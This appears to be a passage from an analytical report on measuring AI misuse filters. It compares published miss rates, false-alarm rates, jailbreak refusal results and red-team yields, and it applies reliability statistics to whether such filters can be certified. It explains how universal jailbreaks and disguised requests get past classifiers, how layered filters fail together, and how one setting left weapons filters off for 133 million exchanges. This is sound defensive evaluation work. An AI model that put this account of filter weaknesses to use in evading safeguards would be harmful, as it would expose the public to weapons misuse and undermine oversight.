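| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Model's answer | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

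Each overall figure is higher than the two above it, so it presumably counts a case as caught if the filter flagged either the prompt or the answer. If misses on prompts and answers were independent, the filters would miss 1.3% of biology cases and 5.1% of cybersecurity cases. They missed 5.2% and 19.4%, because the two checks often failed on the same cases. In cybersecurity, checking prompts as well as answers raised the share of cases caught by less than one percentage point.

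The test cases were borderline or plausibly high-risk conversations from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the filters to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour that staff had not seen in real use. Specialists in biology and cybersecurity checked the cases. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so the filters might do better on typical harmful requests. They might also do worse, because the test leaves out any harmful behaviour that nobody has noticed.

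The card doesn't give the number of cases behind these rates, so a reader can't calculate an upper confidence limit. A miss rate of 5.2% could mean five misses in 96 cases, with an upper limit of 10.6%, or 50 misses in 960, with an upper limit of about 6.5%. Under the specimen criterion, which allows at most 5% for weapons and 15% for cyberattacks, both filters would fail on the measured rates alone. The comparison is harsh because the filters are a second line of defence behind the model's own refusals and the cases were deliberately hard, but anyone could make it if the developer published a maximum miss rate.

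The lack of a false-alarm rate is a bigger problem, because a filter that flagged every conversation about biology would catch all the biology cases. OpenAI reports both kinds of error for the model's own refusals, which it tests with the filters off. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, responded safely to 94.3% of severe biology prompts and avoided refusing 98.9% of benign ones. Reporting the same two figures for the filters would provide most of the information needed to describe their operating point.

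OpenAI also states that its cybersecurity safeguards for Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. Either a better ranking or a lower threshold could have that effect. The company acknowledges that the safeguards hinder some harmless users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. That option makes each false alarm less disruptive, which is a reason to tolerate more of them, but readers can't tell from this how many there are.

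OpenAI also published a detection rate for threats it expects from future models. Its staff worked with outside experts on scenarios in which a model helps create a new biological threat, and turned them into six proxy tasks, which stand in for the real work but aren't dangerous. Red-teamers attempted the tasks, and the safeguards caught 93.5% of their key prompts. OpenAI calls this an early result and is adding more scenarios. The figure is a share of prompts, and a task may need many prompts, so it is not the chance of stopping someone who attempts a whole task.

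### The same model at 94% and 10%

The choice of harmful cases can affect the results more than the filter or the model does. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card reports tests of several models on a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% of the jailbreaks that sought severe biological help, although it had responded safely to 94.3% of severe biology prompts in the other test. The filters were off in both tests.

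The low score is partly due to how OpenAI made the test. Other AI models wrote the jailbreaks with instructions to defeat earlier GPT models, so the set over-represents attacks that worked on models like Sol. GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2% of the same prompts. Astra's training included jailbreaks from some of the attackers, but half of the test prompts came from an attacker that had supplied none of its training data. Even if all of Astra's failures were in that half, it would still have refused 96.4% of that attacker's prompts. This is good evidence of progress against this sort of attacker, but weaker evidence about human attackers who study Astra itself.

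OpenAI printed 95% confidence intervals beside these refusal rates (7.4% to 13.5% for Sol), which the GPT-5.6 card lacks for the filters.

A filter's setting can also differ between users. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary in Astra to accounts it considers high-risk, while organisations that pass its checks can get more permissive settings for defensive security work. With the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that demonstrates a software flaw is real. It completed 92% in Daybreak Blue, the programme for approved defenders. Nearly all the standard refusals would be false alarms if the user were an approved defender, but OpenAI intends them for anonymous users. Developers who report a false-alarm rate for cybersecurity therefore need to specify the type of user as well as the type of request.

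### Anthropic's change of yardstick

Anthropic reported both kinds of error for its first Constitutional Classifiers, which it trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. According to Anthropic, the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Dividing 4.4 by 86 gives a miss rate of about 5% among attacks that would have succeeded without the classifiers. This miss rate and the increase in refusals together come close to an operating point.

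The headline figures for the successor, which the company announced in January 2026, were a refusal rate of 0.05% and one serious break-in across 198,000 red-team attempts. The refusal rate can be cautiously compared with the old one, but the break-in rate can't be compared with the earlier 4.4% because it counts successful strategies, while the 4.4% counts successful prompts.

Anthropic reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the earlier design with thresholds set to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and that version refused 0.073% of real traffic. The new system's rate is only about a third lower than that, so much of the 87% drop may come from where the team set the thresholds. The 0.05% also includes any requests the system was right to flag, so it slightly overstates the false-alarm rate.

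The closest thing to a miss-rate test in the newer work is Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of individual classifiers. They collected about 7,000 red-team exchanges seeking information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, all from people whose exchanges had never been used in training. They set every classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat and measured how often it missed attacks. The best linear probe missed about 1.4%, and combining it with a small language model lowered the miss rate further.

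This design meets most of the miss-rate criterion's requirements: a stated limit on flags, a threshold set by that limit, and fresh harmful cases. But it sets no maximum attack success rate. The reported rate may also be slightly too low, because the team counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, even after some of the answer had appeared. A 0.1% flag rate on general chat doesn't apply to scientists' requests. The probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did.

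### Break-ins per thousand attempts

Anthropic mainly measures the new system's robustness by red-team yield, the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per thousand attempts. Red-teamers looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight weapons-related questions. An answer counted if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an unguarded model's answer. A strategy was a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight questions.

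Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems this way. The 95% intervals in this table treat attempts as independent:

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | 95% interval | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for whole exchanges | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 | 0.038% |
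| Two classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier (final system) | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 | 0.050% |

The final system has the lowest yield, but one vulnerability is very little evidence. If the final system were exactly as easy to break as the earlier design, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 15% of the time. The data don't distinguish it at all from the two systems in the middle rows, both of which also refused less real traffic.

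Attempts aren't independent. The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, or about half a minute per attempt, so most attempts are small steps in a longer search. A tester who sends ten minor variations where another sends one will find a tenth as many vulnerabilities per attempt, even if both make the same discoveries. Counting vulnerabilities per hour of work avoids that problem, though the result still depends on the testers' skill.

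Attackers' skill affected the results for the two-stage system. Nobody in the bounty programme found a strategy that got it to answer all eight questions in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort, so the bounty's low yield applies only to the people who took part.

Under this cut-off, a strategy that worked on five of the eight questions would not count as high-risk, although the safeguards would have failed on 62.5% of them. Anthropic chose it because it worries most about universal jailbreaks, the strategies that work on most questions and would carry an attacker through a long project. Yield suits that concern. It also reflects how red-teamers change their approach when a prompt fails, which a fixed list of prompts can't measure. But no formula converts yield into a miss rate, so a yield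 of 0.005 per thousand does not mean a miss rate of 0.0005%.

### Agreement with a stronger classifier

Developers sometimes use another filter as the reference standard. Self-assessment, a method published in October 2026, flags 78% of what a stronger classifier flags at a 1% false-alarm rate, and 94% of high-priority cases. These figures are useful to a team that wants a cheap substitute for an expensive classifier, but they are not detection rates, because the stronger classifier also makes mistakes.

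Suppose the stronger classifier catches 80% of harmful cases and half of its flags are correct. The 78% agreement is then an average over two equally large groups, its correct flags and its false alarms. The true detection rate depends on how the agreement divides between them, and on what happens to the 20% of harmful cases that the stronger classifier misses:

| Self-assessment flags | Example A | Example B |
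|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases the stronger classifier caught | 60% | 96% |
| The stronger classifier's false alarms | 96% | 60% |
| Agreement | 78% | 78% |
| Harmful cases the stronger classifier missed | 10% | 50% |
| True detection rate | 50% | 87% |

In example A, the low-compute method has mostly copied the stronger classifier's mistakes. In example B, it has learned something closer to the real distinction and catches half of what the stronger classifier misses. A test that treated the stronger classifier's decisions as correct would count those catches as false alarms.

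The 94% for high-priority cases suggests that the disagreements are mostly about milder material, but it leaves out any serious case that the stronger classifier missed. To get a detection rate, people would have to label a sample of cases chosen without using either classifier.

### Tests by outsiders

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* introduces the benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of harmful queries and allowed 95.3% of benign ones. The benchmark has three sets of material, covering potential catastrophes, biomedical research that someone could misuse, and related biology. Because it measures both kinds of error, its results are close to those needed to apply the miss-rate criterion.

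GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the harmful queries, but its figures match those in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, which tested the model with OpenAI's biological filters off. Astra was tested with its safeguards on. Some of the apparent gain in detection, and some of the rise in refusals of benign queries from 1% to 4.7%, may therefore come from switching on the filters. SecureBio also reports that the best models refuse more than 90% of high-risk prompts, so Astra's 82.9% with safeguards on is not outstanding.

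Astra did much better in OpenAI's own tests, where it responded safely to 99.8% of severe biology prompts and 97.0% of dual-use ones without the filters. The prompts differ, which could explain the gap, but SecureBio may also want models to refuse some things that OpenAI's policy allows. In that case, part of the 17.1% miss rate reflects a disagreement about what counts as harmful, which changing the threshold wouldn't settle. OpenAI adds that, in the earlier assessment of Sol, SecureBio noted that the answers models give when they don't refuse vary in risk. Anyone who bases an acceptance criterion on an outside benchmark has to adopt the benchmark's list of harmful queries or state where the criterion departs from it.

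The newest outside test shows why testers should also measure each safeguard layer separately. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers the model that OpenAI released on 17 November 2026. One benchmark tests whether an AI agent will help get dangerous DNA orders past suppliers' screening. The system refused every request with the production safeguards on. The first version SecureBio received refused only 2.1% of requests when the biological classifiers were off, while earlier models had refused 100% in the same condition.

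A test of the complete system would have missed this weakness, because the filters blocked everything that the model would have accepted. The weakness matters if an attacker gets past the filters or if OpenAI switches them off for a trusted customer. SecureBio sent its preliminary findings on 30 October, four days after getting access, and OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even with the classifiers off. This is a good result for outside testing, but the 100% refusal rate was measured on the same benchmark that exposed the fault, so a fresh set of requests would test the repair better.

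Outsiders can examine downloadable filters more thoroughly because they can set the threshold and run as many cases as they like. In Hu's comparison, *Safety-Flag*, two such filters missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful items. Those rates are far higher than any in OpenAI's cards, but the harmful items cover other subjects and the filters are much smaller, so the rates are weak evidence about large developers' private filters.

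### Which harmless users?

*Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a study by the biology software company LatchBio, reports that one set-up with GPT-5.5 refused 60% of routine biology tasks. The provider's filter caused two-thirds of those refusals, blocking 40% of all requests before the model could decide. The prompts in this part of the study were unusual because the agent had to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. They also mentioned biosecurity risk, which probably made them look more suspicious, so an ordinary biologist would not necessarily have 40% of requests blocked.

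Even so, published rates for refusing harmless requests cover an enormous range:

| Measured by | Harmless requests | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | All real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05% |
| OpenAI | Benign biology prompts, GPT-6 Astra without filters | 2.2% |
| SecureBio | Benign biology queries, GPT-6 Astra with safeguards | 4.7% |
| LatchBio | Routine biology tasks framed as risk assessments, one GPT-5.5 set-up | 60% |

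The systems and the people asking questions both differ. Most chatbot users never mention a pathogen, which lowers the false alarm rate across all traffic. If 1% of traffic is harmless biology and a filter blocks 4.7% of it and nothing else, the filter blocks 0.047% of all traffic. Anthropic's 0.05% and SecureBio's 4.7% could then describe filters that are equally strict with biologists. A limit on false alarms across all traffic protects the service as a whole, and a second limit for users in the affected field would protect the people who get most of the false alarms.

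### Traffic that never reaches the filter

All of these error rates assume that the filter is running. Anthropic's classifiers for chemical and biological weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced roughly 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat model.

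If a share u of harmful exchanges bypasses the filter and the filter misses a share m of the rest, the true miss rate is

u + (1 − u)m.

If a filter has a measured miss rate of 1% but 2% of harmful exchanges bypass it, the true miss rate is about 3%, and no improvement to the classifier could bring it below 2%. The published account does not show how many of the 133 million exchanges were harmful. Contractors rating answers are probably less dangerous than the public, but the missing logs make that hard to check. Developers who publish a miss rate should also publish the share of traffic that the filter covers.

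### Standards for release

To release a model, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In its announcement before the Astra launch, OpenAI described the decision in those terms and delayed parts of the release to strengthen the protections. The standard therefore has some effect, but it doesn't include a number that would let someone outside the company predict the decision from the test results.

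The GPT-5.6 launch shows how much room this leaves for judgment. In every round of testing up to the launch, the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each one, and the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. A rule requiring one round of testing with no universal jailbreaks would have stopped the release. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient, partly because it thinks a serious attack needs many successful steps. It also reported that, with its own best universal jailbreak, the model solved 10.0% of a set of hacking tasks in the first round and none after further fixes. That result confirms that the fixes worked against a known attack, but it doesn't estimate how well the next attack will work.

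Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, summarises OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), which covers the following generation of models. After testing showed that resistance to jailbreaks had worsened in some respects, OpenAI changed both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Mowshowitz credits the company with reporting this plainly and notes that the change only partly made up for the decline. A limit set beforehand would have determined how much decline was acceptable and whether the partial repair was enough.

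Anthropic's standard is more detailed. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger protections for models with more dangerous capabilities. In a May 2025 report on the level called ASL-3, Anthropic had to show that its safeguards were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model's knowledge of weapons, which the policy breaks down into seven criteria. The evidence included large-scale red-teaming, automated tests and a check on how quickly the company could respond to new jailbreaks. This range of evidence is sensible, since a miss rate alone can't measure speed of response. But careful readers could still disagree about whether a system is robust to persistent attempts, and a miss-rate limit would leave much less room for disagreement.

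Anthropic's classifiers block a "safety margin" of benign and low-risk requests as a precaution, and Anthropic made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. In the terms used here, it lowered the threshold and accepted more false alarms in return for fewer misses. Anthropic's explanation makes the direction of the trade clear, but readers would need the false-alarm and miss rates at both the old and new settings to judge whether the trade was a good one.

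GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, reports that no agreed standard exists for judging these filters. It proposes shared benchmarks and regular reporting of false alarms. The reporting would be easier to carry out. Anthropic needed no labels for its month of real traffic, and OpenAI already samples real conversations to forecast how a new model will behave, estimating rates as low as 8.6 violations of its harassment policy per 100,000 turns. Either company could publish the share of traffic that each filter blocks.

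OpenAI's 94.8% and Anthropic's 0.005 per thousand can't be compared. Shared benchmarks would fix this, but developers can train on any test they can see, and a public list of prompts that defeat filters would help attackers. An outside body could reduce both risks by keeping its prompts private, but it would still have to decide whose definition of harm to use.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Ending the pause by rule would require a metric and a limit. Red-team yield would be a difficult metric to use. Showing with 95% confidence that it had fallen to half of 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts would take about 1.2 million attempts without finding one, even if every attempt were independent.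 Showing with the same confidence that the miss rate on a fixed set of attacks was below 1% would take 299 cases without a miss, though the result would cover only attacks like those in the set.

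## Can either criterion certify safety against rare harmful failures?

Neither criterion can certify safety against rare harmful failures by itself. Certification means showing, at a stated confidence, that severe failures will stay below a tolerable number over a stated period, such as one in ten years. A miss rate helps because a developer can multiply it by the amount of harmful traffic to estimate how much the filter will miss, but AUC can't be used this way.

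### From a miss rate to failures per year

The service in the earlier examples handles 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, which makes 36,500 harmful exchanges a year. Let H be that number, m the miss rate and s the chance that a missed exchange leads to severe harm. Then

expected severe failures per year = H · m · s.

At a miss rate of 5%, the filter misses 1,825 harmful exchanges a year. If one miss in 100,000 led to severe harm, there would be one severe failure every 55 years on average, but if one in 1,000 did, there would be nearly two a year. A filter test measures the miss rate, m, but not the share of misses that lead to severe harm, s. The number of harmful exchanges, H, is also uncertain, because nobody can count the ones that staff never find.

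A cautious developer could treat every miss as severe. Keeping the expected number of misses to one a year would then require a miss rate of 1 in 36,500, or 0.0027%. By the rule of three, the developer would have to test about 109,000 harmful cases without a miss to show that the filter meets this rate.

No such calculation works for AUC. Suppose a filter has an AUC of 0.99 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. By Sameni's bounds, it could miss from about 350 to all 36,500 harmful exchanges a year. Measuring the AUC more precisely would not narrow this range. The bell-curve model predicts 18,250 misses, but only by assuming the shape of the extreme tail.

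### How far testing can go

Flight-control software engineers ran into this problem decades ago, because regulators wanted catastrophic failures to be rarer than one per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing to that standard would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails about once in 10 billion hours. Seeing one failure would take 1.1 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

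Repairing bugs as they appear doesn't make the method practical. Butler and Finelli projected how the failure rates of six experimental programs would fall with each repair. Finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion from a different direction. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and an observer had no earlier reason to trust or distrust it. The chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

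t₀ / (t₀ + t),

so the odds are even that it will last as long again. For a filter, harmful cases take the place of hours. After 3,000 harmful cases without a miss, the chance of getting through the next 36,500 without one is 3,000/39,500, or 7.6%. The same 3,000 cases would show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.1%. The two results are consistent, because a miss rate of 0.1% still means 36 misses a year.

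An observer who starts with good reasons for confidence, such as the developer's earlier filters all having worked well, can claim more. But Littlewood and Strigini show that a short record of success is weak evidence. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer knew nothing beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five good filters in a row, the sixth still has a one-in-seven chance of falling short, even if it closely resembles the others.

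Filters are easier to certify than flight software in some respects. Nobody expects a filter to miss only one attack in a billion, and Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs infrequently but that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.1 million years to 1.3 years. The same exception covers a filter that receives 100 harmful exchanges a day and can score thousands in minutes.

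The developer lacks enough realistic harmful cases with correct labels. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that the doubts were now about the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of judging whether each result is right. A developer could have a language model write 109,000 attacks overnight, but some would probably be mislabeled, and even with perfect labels the result would apply only to attackers who write like the model.

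Littlewood and Strigini say that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect. They deny having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, though readers have often credited them with one. A 1% miss rate is well within what testing can show if the right cases are tested.

### People who look for the gaps

A miss rate is an average over the cases in a test, but attackers don't pick their methods at random from that test. Suppose there are ten common ways to disguise a harmful request. One gets past the filter half the time and the other nine never do. If attackers use all ten equally, the miss rate is 5%. If they learn which disguise works and 60% of them use it, the miss rate rises to 30% with the same filter. For someone who already knows to use that disguise, it is 50%.

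Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on the environment in which it runs. They knew of no way to predict a program's failure rate in one environment from tests in another.

Testing each disguise separately helps because the developer can see the worst result as well as the average, but each miss rate is then estimated from fewer cases. If a filter misses none of 1,000 harmful cases, the upper confidence limit on its miss rate is 0.3%. Splitting those cases evenly among ten disguises raises the limit to 3% for each disguise.

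Attackers can also try again. If tries are independent and each gets through with probability m, the chance that at least one of n gets through is 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ:

| Miss rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | almost certain |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost certain |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Independence between attempts is a strong assumption. If 1% of requests always get through and the rest never do, someone who sends the same request 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success. Most attackers' attempts are partly independent, because they reword their requests and a model usually gives a different answer each time, so a filter that reads answers has new text to judge. Someone who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than the table indicates.

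Bans reduce the number of tries an attacker gets. If the service closes an account at its fifth flag, an attacker facing a 1% miss rate has about a 5% chance of getting anything through before the ban. With 20 accounts, the chance rises to 63%. A developer who relies on bans therefore needs to know how hard it is for a banned person to open another account.

### Harms outside the test

A test gives no miss rate for a kind of harm that it leaves out. The Good–Turing estimate can at least suggest how much is missing. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's from their wartime codebreaking. The tester sorts N harmful cases into kinds and counts n₁, the number of kinds that occur exactly once. Then

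chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ n₁ / N.

We can see why by removing one of the N cases at random and treating it as the next to arrive. It counts as new only if it was the only example of its kind, which is true of n₁ of the N cases.

Suppose a collection of 1,000 attacks contains 30 kinds that each appear only once. About 3% of future attacks should then be of new kinds. If the filter misses 1% of attacks of familiar kinds and every attack of a new kind, its overall miss rate is about 4%, and about three-quarters of the misses come from kinds the test never included.

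The estimate assumes that future attacks come from the same source as the collection and that each case is drawn independently. If red-teamers write 20 variants of every attack they think of, no kind of attack will have only one example, so the estimate will be zero no matter how many kinds they missed. The estimate also depends on how finely the tester divides attacks into kinds, and it doesn't account for methods that people invent because the filter blocks the old ones.

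Another approach is to use test tasks that should be easier to get help with than the real harmful tasks. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) suggest this in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* for areas such as malware, where there are too many routes to harm to list. If people can't get help with a task that is unusually simple or close to legitimate work, they probably can't get help with the others. The developer needs evidence or expert judgement to support this inference.

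Misses also differ in severity. A test might contain 990 minor cases and ten grave ones, each of which would do 1,000 times as much harm as a minor case. A filter that misses ten minor cases and five grave ones has a miss rate of 1.5%, but 46% when cases are weighted by harm. Separate limits for each class of harm help, but even within a class, one answer may repeat a textbook while another solves the problem that was holding an attacker back. Clymer and colleagues would grade each answer from 0, for no help at all, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. That scale measures help to the attacker, so somebody still has to estimate the resulting harm.

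### Does severe harm take many steps?

OpenAI argues in its GPT-5.6 card that a single miss seldom matters. It expects that someone trying to cause severe biological harm would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, so frequent refusals and bans would slow the person down even if some answers got through. It expects cyberattacks to require dozens to hundreds of turns with the model.

The argument is strong if misses are independent. Suppose an attacker needs five harmful answers, the filter misses 5% of harmful requests, and the service permanently bans the attacker at the tenth flag. The chance of getting five answers before the ban is about 1 in 2,300. Without bans, the attacker would eventually get them, after 100 tries on average. Needing several answers therefore protects people mainly because failed tries can have consequences for the attacker, such as a ban.

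Now suppose that 5% of attackers have a method that always works and the other 95% have none. If all of them send the same number of requests, the miss rate is still 5%. But one attacker in 20 gets all five answers, more than 100 times the earlier chance. Bans make no difference because the filter never flags those attackers.

OpenAI accepts much of this. It focuses on universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, and thinks some probably exist for any model. It worries less about jailbreaks that work on only one task, because an attacker who needs a new one for each step has to put in more and more effort and gets worse results from the model.

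Universal jailbreaks can leave a model's performance nearly unchanged. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 83.0% of hacking tasks with the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search, and on 83.6% without it. The universal jailbreaks that the UK's AI Security Institute found also appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. Real attackers would probably need longer to find such jailbreaks because, unlike the institute, they can't see the monitor's reasoning or get immediate feedback on its decisions.

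The many-steps argument is therefore persuasive for people who have to beat the filter anew each time, but much less so for anyone with a method that keeps working. For biology, OpenAI itself presents the need for repeated help as a hypothesis. A miss rate can't test that hypothesis, because the same 5% miss rate is consistent with both cases above. To test it, someone would have to follow individual attackers through whole projects.

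### Do layers multiply protection?

Another reply is that no developer relies on a single filter. If two filters each miss 5% of harmful cases and their misses are independent, only 0.25% of cases get past both. If they miss the same cases, 5% do, and the second filter adds nothing. In general,

joint miss rate = m₁ · m₂ + c,

where c is the covariance between the two filters' misses. If the misses have a correlation of 0.2, the joint rate is 1.2%, nearly five times what independence would give.

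Aircraft designers hoped to use the same multiplication by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, the system fails on about 3 inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli argue that independence is a reasonable assumption for worn-out hardware, which engineers can isolate and power separately, but not for mistakes in reasoning, which different teams can share. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

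Shared mistakes only partly explain why filters fail together. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software versions tend to fail together even if their developers had nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one harmful request in ten is cleverly disguised, and two filters each miss 41% of the disguised requests and 1% of the plain ones. Each filter then misses 5% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both filters miss 1.7% of harmful requests, almost seven times the 0.25% that a developer would get by multiplying the overall rates.

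Layers still help, since 1.7% is much better than 5%. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence in *Modelling software design diversity* that using several versions of software is at least somewhat more reliable than using one. OpenAI trains its models to refuse biological misuse separately from training its classifiers, to "decorrelate" the two. That is sensible, but a well-disguised request is still hard to recognise. When OpenAI's monitors checked both prompts and answers in the test described earlier, they missed about four times as many cases as they would have if the two checks had missed cases independently. Those two checks are more alike than a model and a classifier are, so the figure may overstate the dependence between properly separate layers.

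To test whether layers miss cases independently, evaluators can run every layer on the same harmful cases and count those that get past all of them. If two filters each miss 50 of 1,000 cases, independence predicts two or three joint misses, so 17 would be a clear warning that their misses are correlated. Finding none would not show with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below the predicted 0.25%, because that takes about 1,200 cases without a joint miss.

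Testing the second filter only on cases that the first one missed does not reduce the total number of cases needed. The second filter would have to catch 59 of the first filter's misses in a row to show that it misses fewer than 5% of them. Since the first filter misses one case in 20, collecting 59 misses takes about 1,200 cases.

Butler and Finelli show how assuming independence instead can mislead a developer. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably contain no joint failure. Anyone who took that as evidence of independence would rate the system more than 300 times as reliable as it is.

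### Forecasting failures from a test without any

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use probabilities instead of pass-or-fail results to learn about future failures from a test that had none. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that almost always produces a refusal may still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability, and they study how the largest of these probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases.

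They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, implies that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If Q(n) is the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, then Q(n) rises in a straight line with log n. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of prompts expected in service.

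Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. Extending the line gives 0.6% for the most effective prompt in 10,000 and 2% for the most effective in 100,000. A developer who had tested 1,000 prompts and seen only refusals would learn that, among the first 100,000 prompts the service receives, there will probably be one that elicits a harmful response about 2% of the time.

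The team tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, the figure was 72%. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but without a forecast, a test with no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate.

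Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a key ingredient or term. In that experiment, the method was 75% accurate at predicting whether the most dangerous prompt would succeed more than half the time.

The experiments tested models rather than filters. To adapt the method, a tester could sample many answers to each harmful prompt and measure how often an answer gets past the filter. A filter that reads only prompts usually makes the same decision each time it sees the same prompt, so the tester would need another continuous measure, such as how far each prompt's score lies above the threshold.

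The forecast depends on the prompts in service coming from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt, though they acknowledge that real attackers may. They also checked forecasts only up to 1,000 times the size of the test, while a large service may receive billions of prompts. They expect the line to continue, and it may, but Butler and Finelli's warning about extrapolation applies here too. A model that fits moderate failure rates can be wrong about very low ones, and no practical experiment would reveal the error. The method is therefore a good way to spot trouble early, but much weaker as proof that there will be none.

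### A gap that no metric could reveal

Neither the miss rate nor the AUC could have revealed the gap described in the previous section, when Anthropic's weapons filters were off for 133 million contractor exchanges, because both are measured in tests where the filter is running.

In this incident, a single setting disabled both the blocking and the logging, which also shows that layers can fail together for reasons unrelated to difficult prompts. The contractors' employers provided another layer by screening them, but The Next Web reports that Anthropic believes a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of those firms, for example as a red-teamer.

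Anthropic later had its model Claude Sonnet 5 read everything that people had sent during the period. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 came from elsewhere. That is fairly reassuring for 133 million exchanges, but the reviewing model is also a classifier with a miss rate. If all 62 were truly harmful and the model caught half of such transcripts, the real number would be 124.

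Staff could have exposed the fault much sooner by regularly sending a few known harmful prompts through every route to the model. This check reveals an unfiltered route at the first attempt. It needs no statistics, but somebody has to list all the routes.

### Making the miss rate part of a larger argument

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides one broad claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Engineers in other industries have long used safety cases. Clymer and colleagues sketch one for an AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. The top claim is that expected harm from the assistant, with its safeguards, stays below a threshold. Supporting claims cover the test requests, the skill of the red team, the speed of repairs and whether the safeguards stay in place.

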